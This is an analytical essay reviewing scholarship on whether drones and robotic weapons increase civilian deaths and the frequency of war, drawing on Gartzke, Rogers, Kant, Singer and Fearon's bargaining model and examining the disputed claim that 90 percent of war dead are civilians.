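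Kahn's argument is mainly about enemy soldiers, and it is a moral claim, so casualty counts can't refute it. Accepting it would still make a large difference to civilians. Soldiers may sometimes blow up a building with bystanders inside if the target is important enough, but police officers may not do so to kill a suspect. If riskless war is policing, most of the civilian deaths that proportionality now permits would be unlawful killings.

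### When there are only machines to shoot at

In *Blood and robots* (2019), Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, asks how an army without robots will respond to one that has them. He treats war as a way to settle disputes when talking has failed. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is and how much it is willing to suffer, until one of them prefers a bad settlement to more suffering. A country that fights with robots reveals little about its willingness to suffer, because losing them does not hurt it much. Gartzke expects such wars to be more frequent and less decisive. He also expects them to make civilians more attractive targets, and he uses two scenarios to show why.

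In a one-sided robot war, only one army has the machines. Gartzke regards American operations in Pakistan and Yemen as early examples. The weaker side may shoot down a drone, but the owner sends another. If the weaker side gives up the open fight, it can submit, hide and wait, or look for people it can hurt. Those people are the stronger side's leaders, supply workers, allies and finally its population. Gartzke cites Somalia in 1993 to show how well this can work. The warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid's forces killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, and President Clinton withdrew American forces. Gartzke infers that an enemy that cannot reach any soldiers will try to get the same result by killing civilians.

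The weaker side's own civilians are in more danger too. Its fighters move into cities to escape the machines and get closer to targets, and the machines follow them. Gartzke's mechanism therefore endangers the stronger side's civilians through terrorism and the weaker side's civilians through attacks on the fighters hiding among them.

When two robot armies fight, one may destroy the other while killing very few people, especially if the battle takes place somewhere empty. But, as Scharre also warned, the loser can refuse to surrender and can build more robots. The winner can then offer generous terms or bomb the factories. If robots also run the factories, bombing them may kill almost nobody, and the loser can still refuse to surrender. Gartzke concludes that a winner who wants more than a modest concession will have to threaten civilians, the only people left to threaten. He compares this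 to the Second World War, when Allied governments that had planned to fight precisely and at a distance bombed cities.

### Do destroyed machines hurt enough?

The argument depends on the premise that losing equipment will not make a determined government settle. Gartzke's main examples are Iraq and Japan. In 1991, weeks of bombing wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces without making Iraq leave Kuwait. In 1945, Japan's leaders kept preparing to fight with their industry in ruins, and surrendered only after two atomic bombs had killed enormous numbers of civilians.

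Neither example shows the effect of losing machines alone. Iraq lost soldiers as well as palaces, and Shaw puts its military dead at between 20,000 and 56,000, many of them killed in the bombing. If Saddam would not withdraw after losses like that, the episode is poor evidence that human deaths persuade when material losses do not. A ground offensive against Iraq's army drove it out of Kuwait in about four days. In Japan, American firebombing had already killed civilians on a vast scale without forcing a surrender, and historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war, in the same week as the atomic bombs, contributed to the decision.

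Kosovo is a difficult case for the premise. The Serbian government gave in before NATO sent in any ground troops, after bombing that killed about 1,500 people by Shaw's estimate. Damage to bridges, power supplies and factories may have been a major reason. Other major reasons may have been the loss of Russian backing or the fear of an invasion, which would have threatened people's lives. The case shows at least that a government can concede on something it cares about without mass killing.

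Gartzke accepts that destroying equipment can be enough to end a war when the country that owns it cares only slightly about the outcome. A war over a fishing ground might end when one navy runs out of robot boats, but a war for a capital city would not.

The argument also has a gap, because it doesn't account for conquest. Gartzke distinguishes conquest from coercion, which needs the loser's consent. An army of ground robots that had beaten its opponent could simply occupy the disputed land, and Gartzke expects automation to make occupation cheaper. The winner would not need to bomb cities to make the loser sign an agreement, although robots policing an occupied town might endanger its inhabitants in other ways.

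Battlefields also have not emptied as much as the scenarios assume. People still have to fly the short-range drones, usually from near the front, and repair and supply them. As long as an enemy can reach those people, it can hurt the army itself, and Gartzke expects it to concentrate on them.

If Gartzke is right, attacks on a country's civilians should increase after it takes its soldiers off the battlefield, and they should come from enemies who can no longer reach those soldiers. The increase has to follow the withdrawal because terrorism and the bombing of cities are much older than drones. A country whose cities were bombed from the first day, while its infantry was still in the trenches, offers little support for the argument. It would count strongly against the argument if weaker opponents mostly gave up or kept attacking the machines, or if governments that had lost their machines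 regularly accepted serious concessions.

### More hours of watching and more targets

Rogers (2014), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Drone Warfare and Civilian Casualties in Gaza*, argues that the qualities that make drones look humane also contribute to civilian deaths. Drones can stay for a long time in places too dangerous for a crew. Over hours of video, operators see more people and buildings that look suspicious. Because a strike is accurate and risks no pilot, a commander has fewer reasons to refuse it. The army then relies on many small attacks over time, each of which may seem defensible on its own.

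Ann Rogers's example is Israel's war in Gaza from 8 July to 26 August 2014. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Investigating the Relationship Between Drone Warfare and Civilian Casualties in Gaza* summarises her as saying that the army used surveillance drones to choose targets before the operation and then bombed them. She adds that there is less reluctance to strike civilians whom powerful states regard as expendable, and that seeing people through a screen may make it easier to treat them as targets. Unlike Shaw's airmen, who hit the wrong thing because they were far away, Rogers's operators hit what they aimed at but had more targets.

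The geographer Derek Gregory objects in *Playing a blinder*, a post on his blog Geographical Imaginations, that Rogers takes the Israeli military at its word when she calls its targeting "highly discriminating". He points to the attacks on hospitals and ambulances and the wholesale destruction of parts of Gaza. If he is right, many of the deaths came from ordinary heavy bombardment and are little evidence about small, precise strikes. Another possible cause is Israel's idea of a legitimate attack, which Rogers thinks differs from the global norm. An army that defines targets loosely would find plenty of them without drones.

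Long surveillance can remove targets as well as add them. An hour of video may show that the men digging beside a road are clearing a ditch, not burying a bomb. Whether longer surveillance leads to more strikes depends on how the army acts when it is unsure. Figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which Gregory reproduces, show more American drone strikes in Pakistan under President Obama than under President Bush, but reported civilian deaths per strike fell from more than three to less than one. When deaths per strike fall that steeply, more strikes need not mean more civilian deaths.

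A casualty count that covers only a year or two can also miss the effect. Borg argues in *Military drones beyond targeted killing* that most Israeli drones are unarmed and matter mainly for the intelligence they provide, and that they make a long, low-intensity conflict sustainable by limiting both Israeli and civilian casualties and spreading them over time. A conflict that kills 300 civilians a year for ten years kills as many as one that kills 3,000 in a single year, but there may be much less pressure to end it.

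More recently, Syed, Bryant and colleagues argue in *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* that Israel's use of small armed quadcopters in Gaza has intensified civilian harm. Their evidence includes medical images of children treated in August and September 2024, which suggest a pattern of precise shots by "sniper" drones. In the full text, published by Costs of War (2026), they write more cautiously that the weapons have "likely increased civilian harm". Wounds can help show what hit a child and how accurately, but not how many children would have been shot if soldiers had been there instead, or whether the drones led the army to attack people it would otherwise have left alone.

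If Rogers is right, an army that acquires drones will attack more often, many of the additional attacks will target people or places it would previously have ignored, and total civilian deaths will rise even if each attack kills fewer. This needs evidence, because the argument would be wrong if drones mostly replaced shells and bombs that the army would have used anyway, or if commanders who could watch a target for longer approved fewer strikes.

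## The case that cheaper war means more war

If drones lead an army to attack more often once a war is under way, they may also make its government more willing to start one. People worried about cheap war long before there were robots. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a state whose citizens must consent to war will be slow to begin one, because they would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. He wrote that a monarch who treats the country as his property gives up none of his banquets, hunts or country houses, so he can decide on war "as on a pleasure party for the most trivial reasons".

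Robots lift only one of these burdens, the fighting. Kant also worried about ways to lighten the others, and he wanted states to stop borrowing for war because credit of the kind England had developed postponed the taxes and gave rulers a "facility in making war". Loans and robots weaken the same restraint, since both let a state fight before its citizens feel the burden. Kant also objected to paying soldiers to kill and be killed, which he thought treated people as "mere machines". An army of robots would meet that objection, but it would also remove one of the citizens' main reasons to refuse war.

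In Kant's argument, citizens hesitate to go to war out of self-interest, whether or not they care about people on the other side. Anything that keeps the burdens of war away from home should therefore weaken their resistance, even if it kills more foreigners.

### Coffins and votes

The military analyst Peter W. Singer supported most American drone strikes, but he argued in *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?* (2012) that drones removed "the last political barriers to war". Fewer than one American adult in 200 was then on active duty. Nobody had bought a war bond in the previous decade, though 85 million Americans had bought them during the Second World War. The main consequence politicians still faced was the death of soldiers, with the condolence letters and news coverage that follow, and Singer thought drones removed that too.

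His main example is Libya in 2011, where NATO bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces. An American law, the War Powers Resolution, requires a president to get authorisation from Congress for military operations longer than 60 days. The White House argued that it was not breaking the law, because the operation involved no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. American drones carried out at least 146 strikes over six months. In June, Gaddafi's forces shot down an American helicopter, and the newspapers ignored it the next day because the helicopter had no crew. Yet the president did notify Congress when he sent 100 soldiers to advise Ugandan forces, with orders not to fight.

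However, American aircraft were already striking Libya in March, and Singer dates the drones' arrival to 23 April. Crewed bombers had also faced almost no risk over Kosovo. Libya is better evidence that safety helped a government keep fighting without a vote than that safety led it to start.

Robots could widen the legal gap that lets presidents use force without Congress. The War Powers Resolution is about deploying troops, so a president who sent only machines might not have to consult Congress, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs*. The law also doesn't mention the CIA, which has carried out its own drone strikes.

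Only survey experiments and the record of past decisions can show whether voters and leaders behave as Kant expected. The argument also has a logical gap, because if one government becomes more willing to fight, its opponent may give in and avoid a war.

### Why a deal should be possible

The American political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because both sides lose lives and resources in a war, both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement ends it. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they failed to agree.

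Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, counting lives, money and damage in the same units as the territory. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both, and Fearon calls this range of splits the bargaining range.

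Now A buys robots and its cost falls to 2. Fighting is worth 58 to A, so the range of possible deals narrows to between 58 and 70. A can insist on more, but both sides still prefer some deals to war. This would be true even if war cost A nothing, as long as it cost B something.

Therefore, even when war is cheap, two sides fight only if something stops them from finding a deal or trusting each other to keep it. Fearon concludes that rational governments usually fail to settle for one of two reasons: they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit to keeping their promises. Cheaper war can make both problems worse.

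### When A has to guess

Suppose A knows only that war would cost B between 0 and *C*, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

Write the demand as 60 + *d*. If B accepts, it keeps 40 − *d*. If B fights, it can expect 40 minus its cost. B therefore fights when its cost is less than *d*, and the chance of that is *d*/*C*. If *a* is A's own cost of war, A's average result is

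*(d/C) × (60 − a) + (1 − d/C) × (60 + d) = 60 + d − (d/C) × (a + d)*

A bigger *d* brings A a better deal if B accepts, but makes it more likely that B will fight. The average is highest where its slope, 1 − (*a* + 2*d*)/*C*, is zero, which gives *d* = (*C* − *a*)/2. A's best demand is then 60 + (*C* − *a*)/2, and the chance of war is

*d/C = (1 − a/C)/2*

If *a* is larger than *C*, A does best to demand 60, which B always accepts.

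The table applies the formula to four cases, with robots cutting their owner's cost to a fifth. The last two columns average over all disputes, including those that end peacefully.

| | A's cost (*a*) | B's highest possible cost (*C*) | A's best demand | Chance of war | A's average loss from war | B's average loss from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 10 | 20 | 65 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
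| Only A has robots | 2 | 20 | 69 | 45% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Only B has robots | 10 | 4 | 60 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Both have robots | 2 | 4 | 61 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In this model, A makes the demand. When only A automates, war becomes almost twice as likely, because A can risk demanding more. A's average loss falls by about two thirds, while B's more than triples. When both sides automate equally, both lose less, and the chance of war returns to 25 percent because it depends only on the ratio of *a* to *C*. When only B automates, war disappears, because A would still lose a lot by fighting and has little to gain from risking a higher demand.

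War is 1.8 times as likely when only A has robots, so the average number of deaths rises unless each war kills at least 44 percent fewer people. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that deaths from extra wars could outweigh the lives saved in each war, even though they generously assume that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than conventional war does. They expect a strong country to face less protest at home when it attacks a weak one. They also expect small clashes between equals that could grow into larger wars. The first worry fits the table well, but the second needs some other mechanism, because the risk in the table doesn't change when both sides automate equally.

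A cannot reliably learn how much war would cost B by asking. A fragile B would have reason to claim that it was ready to fight, because A would demand less if it believed the claim. Fearon proves that announcements alone do not change the risk of war in this game, provided that A does not choose its demands at random. He gives a real example from July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

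### Where the result changes

In the table, both sides know that A would win 60 percent of the time. Suppose instead that A puts its chances at 70 percent while B puts A's chances at 60. With costs of 10 each, A will accept anything above 60 and B will give up as much as 70, so they can still agree. If robots cut both costs to 2, A insists on at least 68 and B will give up no more than 62, so they cannot agree. Higher costs leave more room for a deal when two governments disagree about who would win, and equal automation reduces that room.

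Automation may also make such disagreements more common. Jon Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that many plans for military AI depend on secrecy and surprise. A government that reveals a secret weapon to frighten an opponent also helps the opponent prepare for it. The government may therefore keep the weapon secret, and the opponent then underestimates the government's strength.

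Machines can also hurt the enemy more, and Lindsay notes that this could widen the bargaining range. Suppose that with A's robots, war would cost B between 8 and 28 and cost A 2. A can now demand 68 without any risk. Its best demand is 73, and the chance of war is 25 percent, the same as before anyone had robots. But B now gives up 73 in peacetime instead of 65, a change that would not appear in a count of wars.

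The problem of promises arises when one side expects to grow stronger. Suppose the territory is worth 100 counting all future years, with a tenth of that value coming this year, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 56 percent next year. A can offer B the whole territory this year, but nothing can stop A from later using its new strength to push B down to the least it would accept without fighting. By Fearon's formula, B attacks now if war would cost it less than 4. B therefore waits if war would cost it 10, but attacks if robots cut that cost to 2. This is the opposite of the result in the table, where B's robots prevented war.

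Fearon also treats each country as a single decision-maker that bears the full cost of war. He sets aside leaders who gain from wars while others bear the costs, although he thought them very important in practice. In the formula, Kant's monarch is a ruler whose own cost is zero, which makes the chance of war 50 percent, the highest it can be.

The other simplifications probably matter less to the argument about robots. One is that A and B can divide the territory as finely as they like. Fearon thinks that when governments can't divide something, money or concessions on other issues can usually make up for it, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things really arise because the two sides can't commit to keeping their promises. Different odds for B's cost would change the percentages, but Fearon shows that under broad conditions some risk of war remains once A's own cost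 is low enough.

Even a correct model could not predict which disputes will end in war. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A rise in the chance of war from 25 to 45 percent would show up only across many disputes, so testing for it requires conflict data or repeated wargames.

### Longer wars in new places

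In Fearon's example, war settles the dispute immediately. Real wars usually go on until one side gives up, and Gartzke expects wars fought with machines to last longer. Sending machines is weak evidence of how much their owner cares about the dispute, so the opponent has a reason to hold out in the hope that the owner will lose interest. The weaker side avoids decisive battles, and the outcome depends on which side is willing to keep fighting longer.

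A low monthly death rate may be a poor guide to how many soldiers will die in a war. Suppose a country gives up once it has lost 1,000 soldiers. At 100 deaths a month, it fights for ten months. If machines cut the deaths to 10 a month, it fights for more than eight years and loses the same number. Civilians live through ten times as many months of war, with the hunger and disease that come with it. This is an extreme case, since a country may run out of money or be defeated first. Gartzke also accepts that wars of conquest can be short when the winner has limited aims.

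The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes another way such wars could drag on. If armed groups turn to attacking civilians, as Gartzke predicts, each attack gives the president a reason to send more robots.

The war in Ukraine supports part of this account. Lindsay cites it as evidence that drones can make a contest of endurance worse when both sides have them. But it is not a clean test of Gartzke's claim about machines and resolve, because both armies have kept losing large numbers of soldiers and so have clearly shown what they are willing to suffer.

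Gartzke also writes that automation should mainly "relocate contests". Where everyone can see that the robots would win, the weaker side should concede or make a deal before any fighting starts. Elsewhere, governments will use force over places and issues that were not previously worth a soldier's life. Relocation seems to conflict with his prediction that contests will become more frequent. The two claims are compatible if rivals carry out raids and drone strikes almost continuously while the number of large wars stays flat. Gartzke worries that one of these skirmishes will escalate.

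Gartzke thinks robots could make conquest attractive again by making occupation cheaper. In his view, European empires ended partly because holding down a hostile population took so many soldiers. He also speculates that the same machines would make it cheaper for governments to repress their own people. If he is right, automation threatens Kant's argument in a second way, because citizens who can't resist their government have no say in its wars.

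### When the war is just

A defender of robots can reply that a lower threshold for using force is good when the cause is just, since fear of casualties prevents rescues as well as conquests. In 1994, extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, and no outside power intervened in time to stop them. The memory of American losses in Mogadishu a few months earlier was one reason the United States was reluctant to intervene. It is much less clear that robots could have stopped killers who went from house to house.

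Nathan Wood makes a version of this reply in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*. He thinks direct military help for a victim of unjust aggression is clearly justified, but notes that the risks can make it politically difficult. He argues that autonomous weapons let a state give that help in a less openly hostile way than sending its own combat units. The bargaining model gives this some support, because when the country facing a demand would lose less by fighting, the demand shrinks and war becomes less likely.

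Aggressors can buy robots too, and a government that resists demands in one dispute may be making them in another. Leaders also tend to believe, or at least say, that their own wars are just. *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012) argues that drones may be more ethical in a narrow sense than indiscriminate bombing or a ground war, but that the more important question is whether to use force at all. It also argues that an honest application of just war doctrine would rule out most of the wars that leaders call just.

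A country fighting for its survival will accept almost any losses, so robots add few wars of that kind. They add wars for which leaders would not have risked their own soldiers. Wars to rescue foreigners are often in that group, which is the strength of Wood's case. But the group also includes strikes on minor enemies and interventions with vague aims, and these are probably more common, since governments use force more readily for their own interests than for strangers.

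Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, thinks that the ease of drone strikes also affects how leaders judge them. He argues that the moral rules for drones are the same as for any other weapon, but that the lack of military and political risk tempts leaders to use drones more and to loosen the rules. He believes American presidents have already loosened them without public debate. A defender of drones can fairly answer that the presidents are then at fault, and that fear of casualties was never a good way to tell just wars from unjust ones because it held back both.

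Simmons-Edler and colleagues would keep that restraint by requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield. That would expose soldiers to dangers a machine could face instead, which Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk forbids unless the added restraint counts as a good that no safer means could achieve. Singer's complaint about Libya suggests a possible safer means, which is for legislatures to insist on voting on any long campaign of strikes, whether or not it endangers the country's own soldiers. Such a vote would restore the consent Kant wanted, but not his reason for expecting citizens to refuse, because they would still have little to lose.

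## Whether wars have come to kill more civilians than soldiers

Critics who say that modern warfare moves the danger onto civilians often claim that about one in ten victims of war was a civilian around 1900 (one in twenty in some versions), and nine in ten by the 1990s. Over the same decades armies came to rely on artillery, tanks and aircraft, which Gartzke treats as machines that took over soldiers' work. If the statistic were right, it would be a reason to worry about handing more of the fighting to machines.

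### How refugees became war dead

The Human Security Centre's *Human Security Report 2005* traces the claim that 90 percent of people killed in war are civilians to two publications from 1991. One was *Casualties of Conflict*, a study by Christer Ahlström and Kjell-Åke Nordquist of Uppsala University in Sweden. It stated that nine out of ten "victims (dead and uprooted)" were civilians. The back cover left out the words in brackets, and many readers took "victims" to mean people killed. In the Uppsala data for 1989, about 67 percent of the people killed were civilians.

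Counting refugees as victims quickly raises the civilian share, because nearly all refugees are civilians. If a war kills 67 civilians and 33 soldiers, adding 230 civilian refugees raises the share from 67 to 90 percent. Many wars displace far more people than that for each person they kill. The British political scientist Mary Kaldor writes in *In Defence of New Wars* (2013) that about 4 million people had fled their homes in Iraq at the height of the war in 2006–2008. She also cites a count of around 100,000 civilians killed by violence by 2011. Even if just as many fighters had died, civilians would make up more than 97 percent of the dead and displaced together.

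The other publication was *World Military and Social Expenditures* by the American economist Ruth Leger Sivard, who wrote that the civilian share of deaths in 1990 "appears to have been close to 90%". She included people who died in famines caused by war. The Human Security Centre objects that most people do not think of famine when they hear about civilians killed in war, and that nobody had global figures for war-related famine deaths, so her sources are unclear. Famine deaths belong in a count of the human cost of war, but a comparison with 1900 has to include them in the figure for that year too.

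The 10 percent figure for the civilian share of deaths in the First World War seems to leave out civilians who died of hunger and disease. Nine or ten million soldiers died, and weapons and massacres killed about a million civilians, which gives roughly 10 percent. Hunger and disease killed several million more civilians. The American peace researcher William Eckhardt put the civilian share for that war at 34 percent in *Civilian Deaths in Wartime* (1989), and thought it might be higher because he had not fully counted the influenza epidemic that followed. Anyone who compares 10 percent for 1914–1918 with 90 percent for 1990 is probably comparing deaths from weapons with deaths from all causes.

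Sivard's own later series starts much higher. The United Nations cites her 1996 edition for a civilian share of about 50 percent in the first half of the century, 63 percent in the 1960s and 74 percent in the 1980s. That is a large rise, but far from a reversal in the ratio of civilian to military deaths.

By then the stronger version had spread. In 1996 Graça Machel, a former education minister of Mozambique, reported to the UN General Assembly on children in war and repeated that the civilian share had risen from 5 percent to over 90. UN agencies and the European Union's security strategy made similar claims. In the first edition of *New and Old Wars* (1999), Kaldor claimed that the ratio of military to civilian deaths had gone from eight to one at the start of the century to one to eight in the 1990s.

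### Three centuries at about half

Eckhardt looked at every armed conflict from 1700 to 1987 that involved a government and killed at least 1,000 people a year. He found 471 wars, which killed about 101 million people. Civilians made up about half the dead in each century. Their share was also 50 percent in wars that killed more than 100,000 people, and 48 percent in those that killed more than a million.

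These figures are rough. Eckhardt had estimates of both civilian and military deaths for only 234 of the wars, although those wars accounted for 87 percent of all the deaths. His figure for the eighteenth century is based on ten wars. The Human Security Centre thinks that before 1989 information was too poor for even a crude estimate of civilian deaths worldwide. That would cast as much doubt on Eckhardt's steady 50 percent as on Sivard's rise.

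The two results also conflict less than they seem to. The world wars account for 58 million of the 86 million deaths Eckhardt attributes to the twentieth century, so a rise in the civilian share after 1945 would barely change his average for the century. A change in the kind of war being fought could have caused such a rise, because the civilian share varies greatly from one kind to another.

| Type of war, 1700–1987 | Civilian share of deaths | Civilian deaths |
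|---|---|---|
| International | 46% | 35 million |
| Civil | 69% | 15 million |
| Colonial (a colony fights for independence) | 65% | 3 million together with imperial wars |
| Imperial (a strong state conquers a weaker one) | 59% | see colonial wars |

On Eckhardt's figures, the civilian share of deaths would be 23 percentage points higher in a decade of civil wars than in a decade of international wars, even if the weapons were the same. Most wars since 1945 have been civil wars. In the table, international wars had the lowest civilian share but killed about twice as many civilians as all other types of war combined.

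### Counting the dead since 1989

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts deaths in wars since 1989, mostly from news reports. Using this data, the Human Security Centre estimated that civilians made up between 30 and 60 percent of war deaths in 2002. The range is wide because the reports often don't make clear who was a fighter.

The true share could be higher. Uppsala's researchers leave out a death if they cannot tell which group was responsible. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, unidentified attackers carried out most of the killings, so thousands of probable political murders are missing from the data. Many of the victims were presumably civilians. Counts based on news reports are also two to four times lower than those from surveys or detailed historical investigations. For 1998, the World Health Organization estimated 588,000 war deaths while another dataset had 97,893, and the Human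 Security Centre could not explain the gap.

Eck and Hultman (2007), in *One-Sided Violence Against Civilians in War*, counted only the civilians whom governments and rebel groups killed directly and deliberately in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. They found mostly low levels of such killing, with sharp peaks. The Human Security Centre counted 4,883 deaths from such killings worldwide in 2002, or 18 percent of all reported deaths from political violence. If civilians were 30 to 60 percent of the dead that year, then civilians killed in the fighting itself were 12 to 42 percent.

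Data on deliberate killing cannot show whether an army was careless. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, discusses soldiers who fired on a vehicle and said they believed the people inside were hostile. Without evidence to the contrary, researchers do not record such an attack as deliberate killing of civilians. Risk transfer produces this kind of death, so a low count of massacres is not evidence against Shaw's argument.

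Kaldor now compares all war-related deaths with battle deaths instead, and says this ratio has risen about as much as she originally claimed. But battle deaths include civilians caught in the crossfire, and soldiers also die of disease, so the new ratio doesn't separate civilians from soldiers. It also rises when battles become smaller, which she agrees has happened. In the third edition of *New and Old Wars* (2012), she writes that most of the violence in the recent wars she studies is aimed at civilians, but that these wars almost certainly kill fewer people than older ones did.

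In Bosnia, Kaldor's main case, the civilian share of deaths depends heavily on who is classed as a soldier. The country's information ministry counted 260,000 dead, including 60,000 soldiers, which makes the civilian share 77 percent. A research centre in Sarajevo later documented 97,207 deaths and classed 41 percent as civilian. Kaldor objects that the centre counted all men of military age as soldiers, including nearly all the 8,000 men and boys murdered at Srebrenica. Moving all 8,000 to the civilian side would raise the share from 41 to 49 percent. To reach 90 percent, five in six of the people classed as soldiers would have to have been civilians. Her objection is a good reason to distrust the 41 percent figure, but it is not enough to support the original claim.

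War has become deadlier in recent years, but the recent figures do not include a new global estimate of the civilian share of deaths. *New Wars 2.0* (Albrecht and Vorrath, 2025) reports that more people died in armed conflicts between 2021 and 2024 than in any period since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but the Uppsala totals it cites combine civilians and fighters. The UN recorded at least 33,443 civilian deaths in 2023, 72 percent more than the year before, mainly because of Gaza. One project that monitors explosive weapons found that 73 percent of the casualties it recorded in 2023 were civilians. That figure includes the injured, and it probably overstates the civilian share because armies tend to hide their own losses.

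*Civilian casualty ratio*, an online encyclopedia article, puts the civilian share of deaths at 60 to 67 percent in the Second World War and 46 to 67 percent in Vietnam. It gives 68 percent for the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023 and about 80 percent for the Israeli campaign in Gaza that followed, though Israel disputes the second figure. These shares follow no steady trend.

### Siege, massacre and guerrilla war

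Many civilians have been killed in war with little machinery. For most of history the main weapon against a fortified city was starvation, and Eckhardt notes that famine and disease caused most civilian deaths in war at least until the twentieth century. During the German siege of Leningrad from 1941 to 1944, several hundred thousand civilians died, most of them from hunger. In Rwanda, killers used machetes, clubs and rifles. In such cases the death toll depends mainly on whether someone wants a population to die and can reach it.

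By Eckhardt's figures, civilians made up 76 percent of the dead in ethnic and religious wars and 47 percent in wars over territory. One reason, according to Kaldor, is that a group claiming power in the name of an ethnic identity may try to control territory by driving out everyone else, so attacking civilians becomes its method of war. Groups can do this with simple weapons. Non-state groups committed 77 percent of the deliberate killings that the Human Security Centre counted in 2002, although the Centre warns that governments may have kept some of their own killings out of the news.

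How rebels fight also affects how many civilians die. Guerrillas hide among civilians, and an army that cannot find them may attack the villages that shelter them. Civilians can escape more easily when two forces hold a front line. In Good Authority's *Bridging levels of analysis in the study of conflict*, a political scientist argues that civil wars since the Cold War have harmed civilians less overall, because fewer of them are guerrilla wars and more are fights between evenly matched forces. If so, the civilian share in civil wars may have been falling while the 90 percent figure was becoming popular.

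Counting indirect deaths makes almost any long war in a poor country look like one that killed mainly civilians. *The Many Victims of War* (2008) cites an estimate by the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, of 5.4 million more deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo than peacetime would have brought. The committee attributed more than 90 percent of those deaths to disease and malnutrition. The Human Security Report team objected that the committee had assumed too low a peacetime death rate among infants and surveyed too many of the worst-hit areas.

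Estimates of the extra deaths a war causes depend heavily on the assumed peacetime death rate. In an invented example, 24 of every 1,000 people die each year in a country of 60 million at war. If 18 would have died in peacetime, the war causes 360,000 extra deaths a year. If 21 would have died, it causes 180,000.

The same team later argued that in many long wars the death rate of the whole population falls, because better health care saves more people than the war kills. African Arguments' *Are Wars Becoming Less Lethal?* (2010) criticizes the team for not making clear whether this holds for large wars as well as small ones. A falling death rate also would not show that a war caused no extra deaths, since the rate might have fallen faster without the war.

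Definitions affect the total for a century even more. *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts Between 1945 and 2000*, a monograph by Milton Leitenberg, estimates that about 231 million people were killed or allowed to die by human decision in the twentieth century, including through starvation that governments caused. Eckhardt's figure for wars up to 1987 is 86 million.

### Bombers instead of trenches

The bombing of cities in the Second World War is the best historical test of what happens when a government uses machines to avoid losing soldiers. Britain had lost more than 700,000 soldiers in the First World War. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, argued that bombers could attack an enemy's industry and morale without first defeating its army. American airmen also hoped to win with fewer losses, but they planned to hit selected factories in daylight with an advanced bombsight.

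German defences shot down so many British bombers by day that the RAF turned to flying at night, when crews could hardly find their targets. In August 1941 a British official, David Butt, compared crews' reports with photographs taken during the raids. Of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the government told the RAF's Bomber Command to focus on attacking the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. A series of raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed around 37,000 people.

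Inaccuracy helps to explain Britain's decision to bomb cities, because a city was the only target that crews could reliably hit in the dark. But area attacks on cities continued into 1945, after British crews had become much more accurate.

The American bombing of Japan is a cleaner comparison because the aircraft stayed the same. From late 1944, B-29s attacked aircraft factories from high altitude, but cloud and strong winds led to poor results. In March 1945 their commander, Curtis LeMay, sent them in low at night with incendiary bombs. In one night they killed some 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo. The death toll rose because the orders changed, although LeMay changed them partly because the aircraft had failed at precise bombing.

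It is much less clear that the bombers spared soldiers. Bomber Command lost about 55,000 men, 44 percent of its aircrew. Britain lost roughly half as many service personnel as in the First World War, but the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against the German army and lost more than eight million soldiers. British and American troops still had to invade France. Defenders of the bombing argue that it drew German fighters and guns away from the fronts and may have shortened the war, which would have saved both soldiers and civilians.

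Bombing in the Second World War plainly endangered civilians. Historians' estimates of the number of Germans it killed range from about 350,000 to 600,000, several times the number of British and American airmen who died over Europe. Yet without bombers, Britain might have relied more on blockade, as it did in the First World War, when hunger and related illness killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians.

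Bombing also cannot explain why the civilian share was so much higher in the Second World War than in the First. It killed perhaps a million civilians in Germany and Japan, out of the 40 million or more who died in the war. Most of the others died in massacres, camps and sieges, or from hunger and disease under occupation.

### What the precedent leaves open

The bombing campaigns of the Second World War are useful evidence about how governments choose targets, though a 1943 bomber is a poor comparison for a drone. It carried seven to ten people, many of whom died, and from several miles up they could see little of what they hit. Britain and the United States both began with plans to strike military and industrial targets, and both dropped those plans when precision proved difficult and the war dragged on. Bombers did not force this change, but they made it possible to burn a city hundreds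 of miles behind the front.

The historical record cannot isolate the effect of automation, because no war has been fought both with and without it. The civilian share of deaths is especially unhelpful because it combines deliberate killings with unintended ones, and better sensors could prevent only the unintended ones. Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* uses a dataset by the political scientist Alexander Downes to separate the two in wars between states. Unintended killings made up 17 percent of civilian deaths between 1823 and 1900, and 59 percent since 1990. The post suggests that part of the change may come from armies targeting civilians less often. It goes too far in calling the unintended deaths legal, since an attack can break the law even if nobody meant to kill civilians. But if the figures are right, accurate weapons could prevent a larger share of civilian deaths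 in wars between states than they could have in the nineteenth century.

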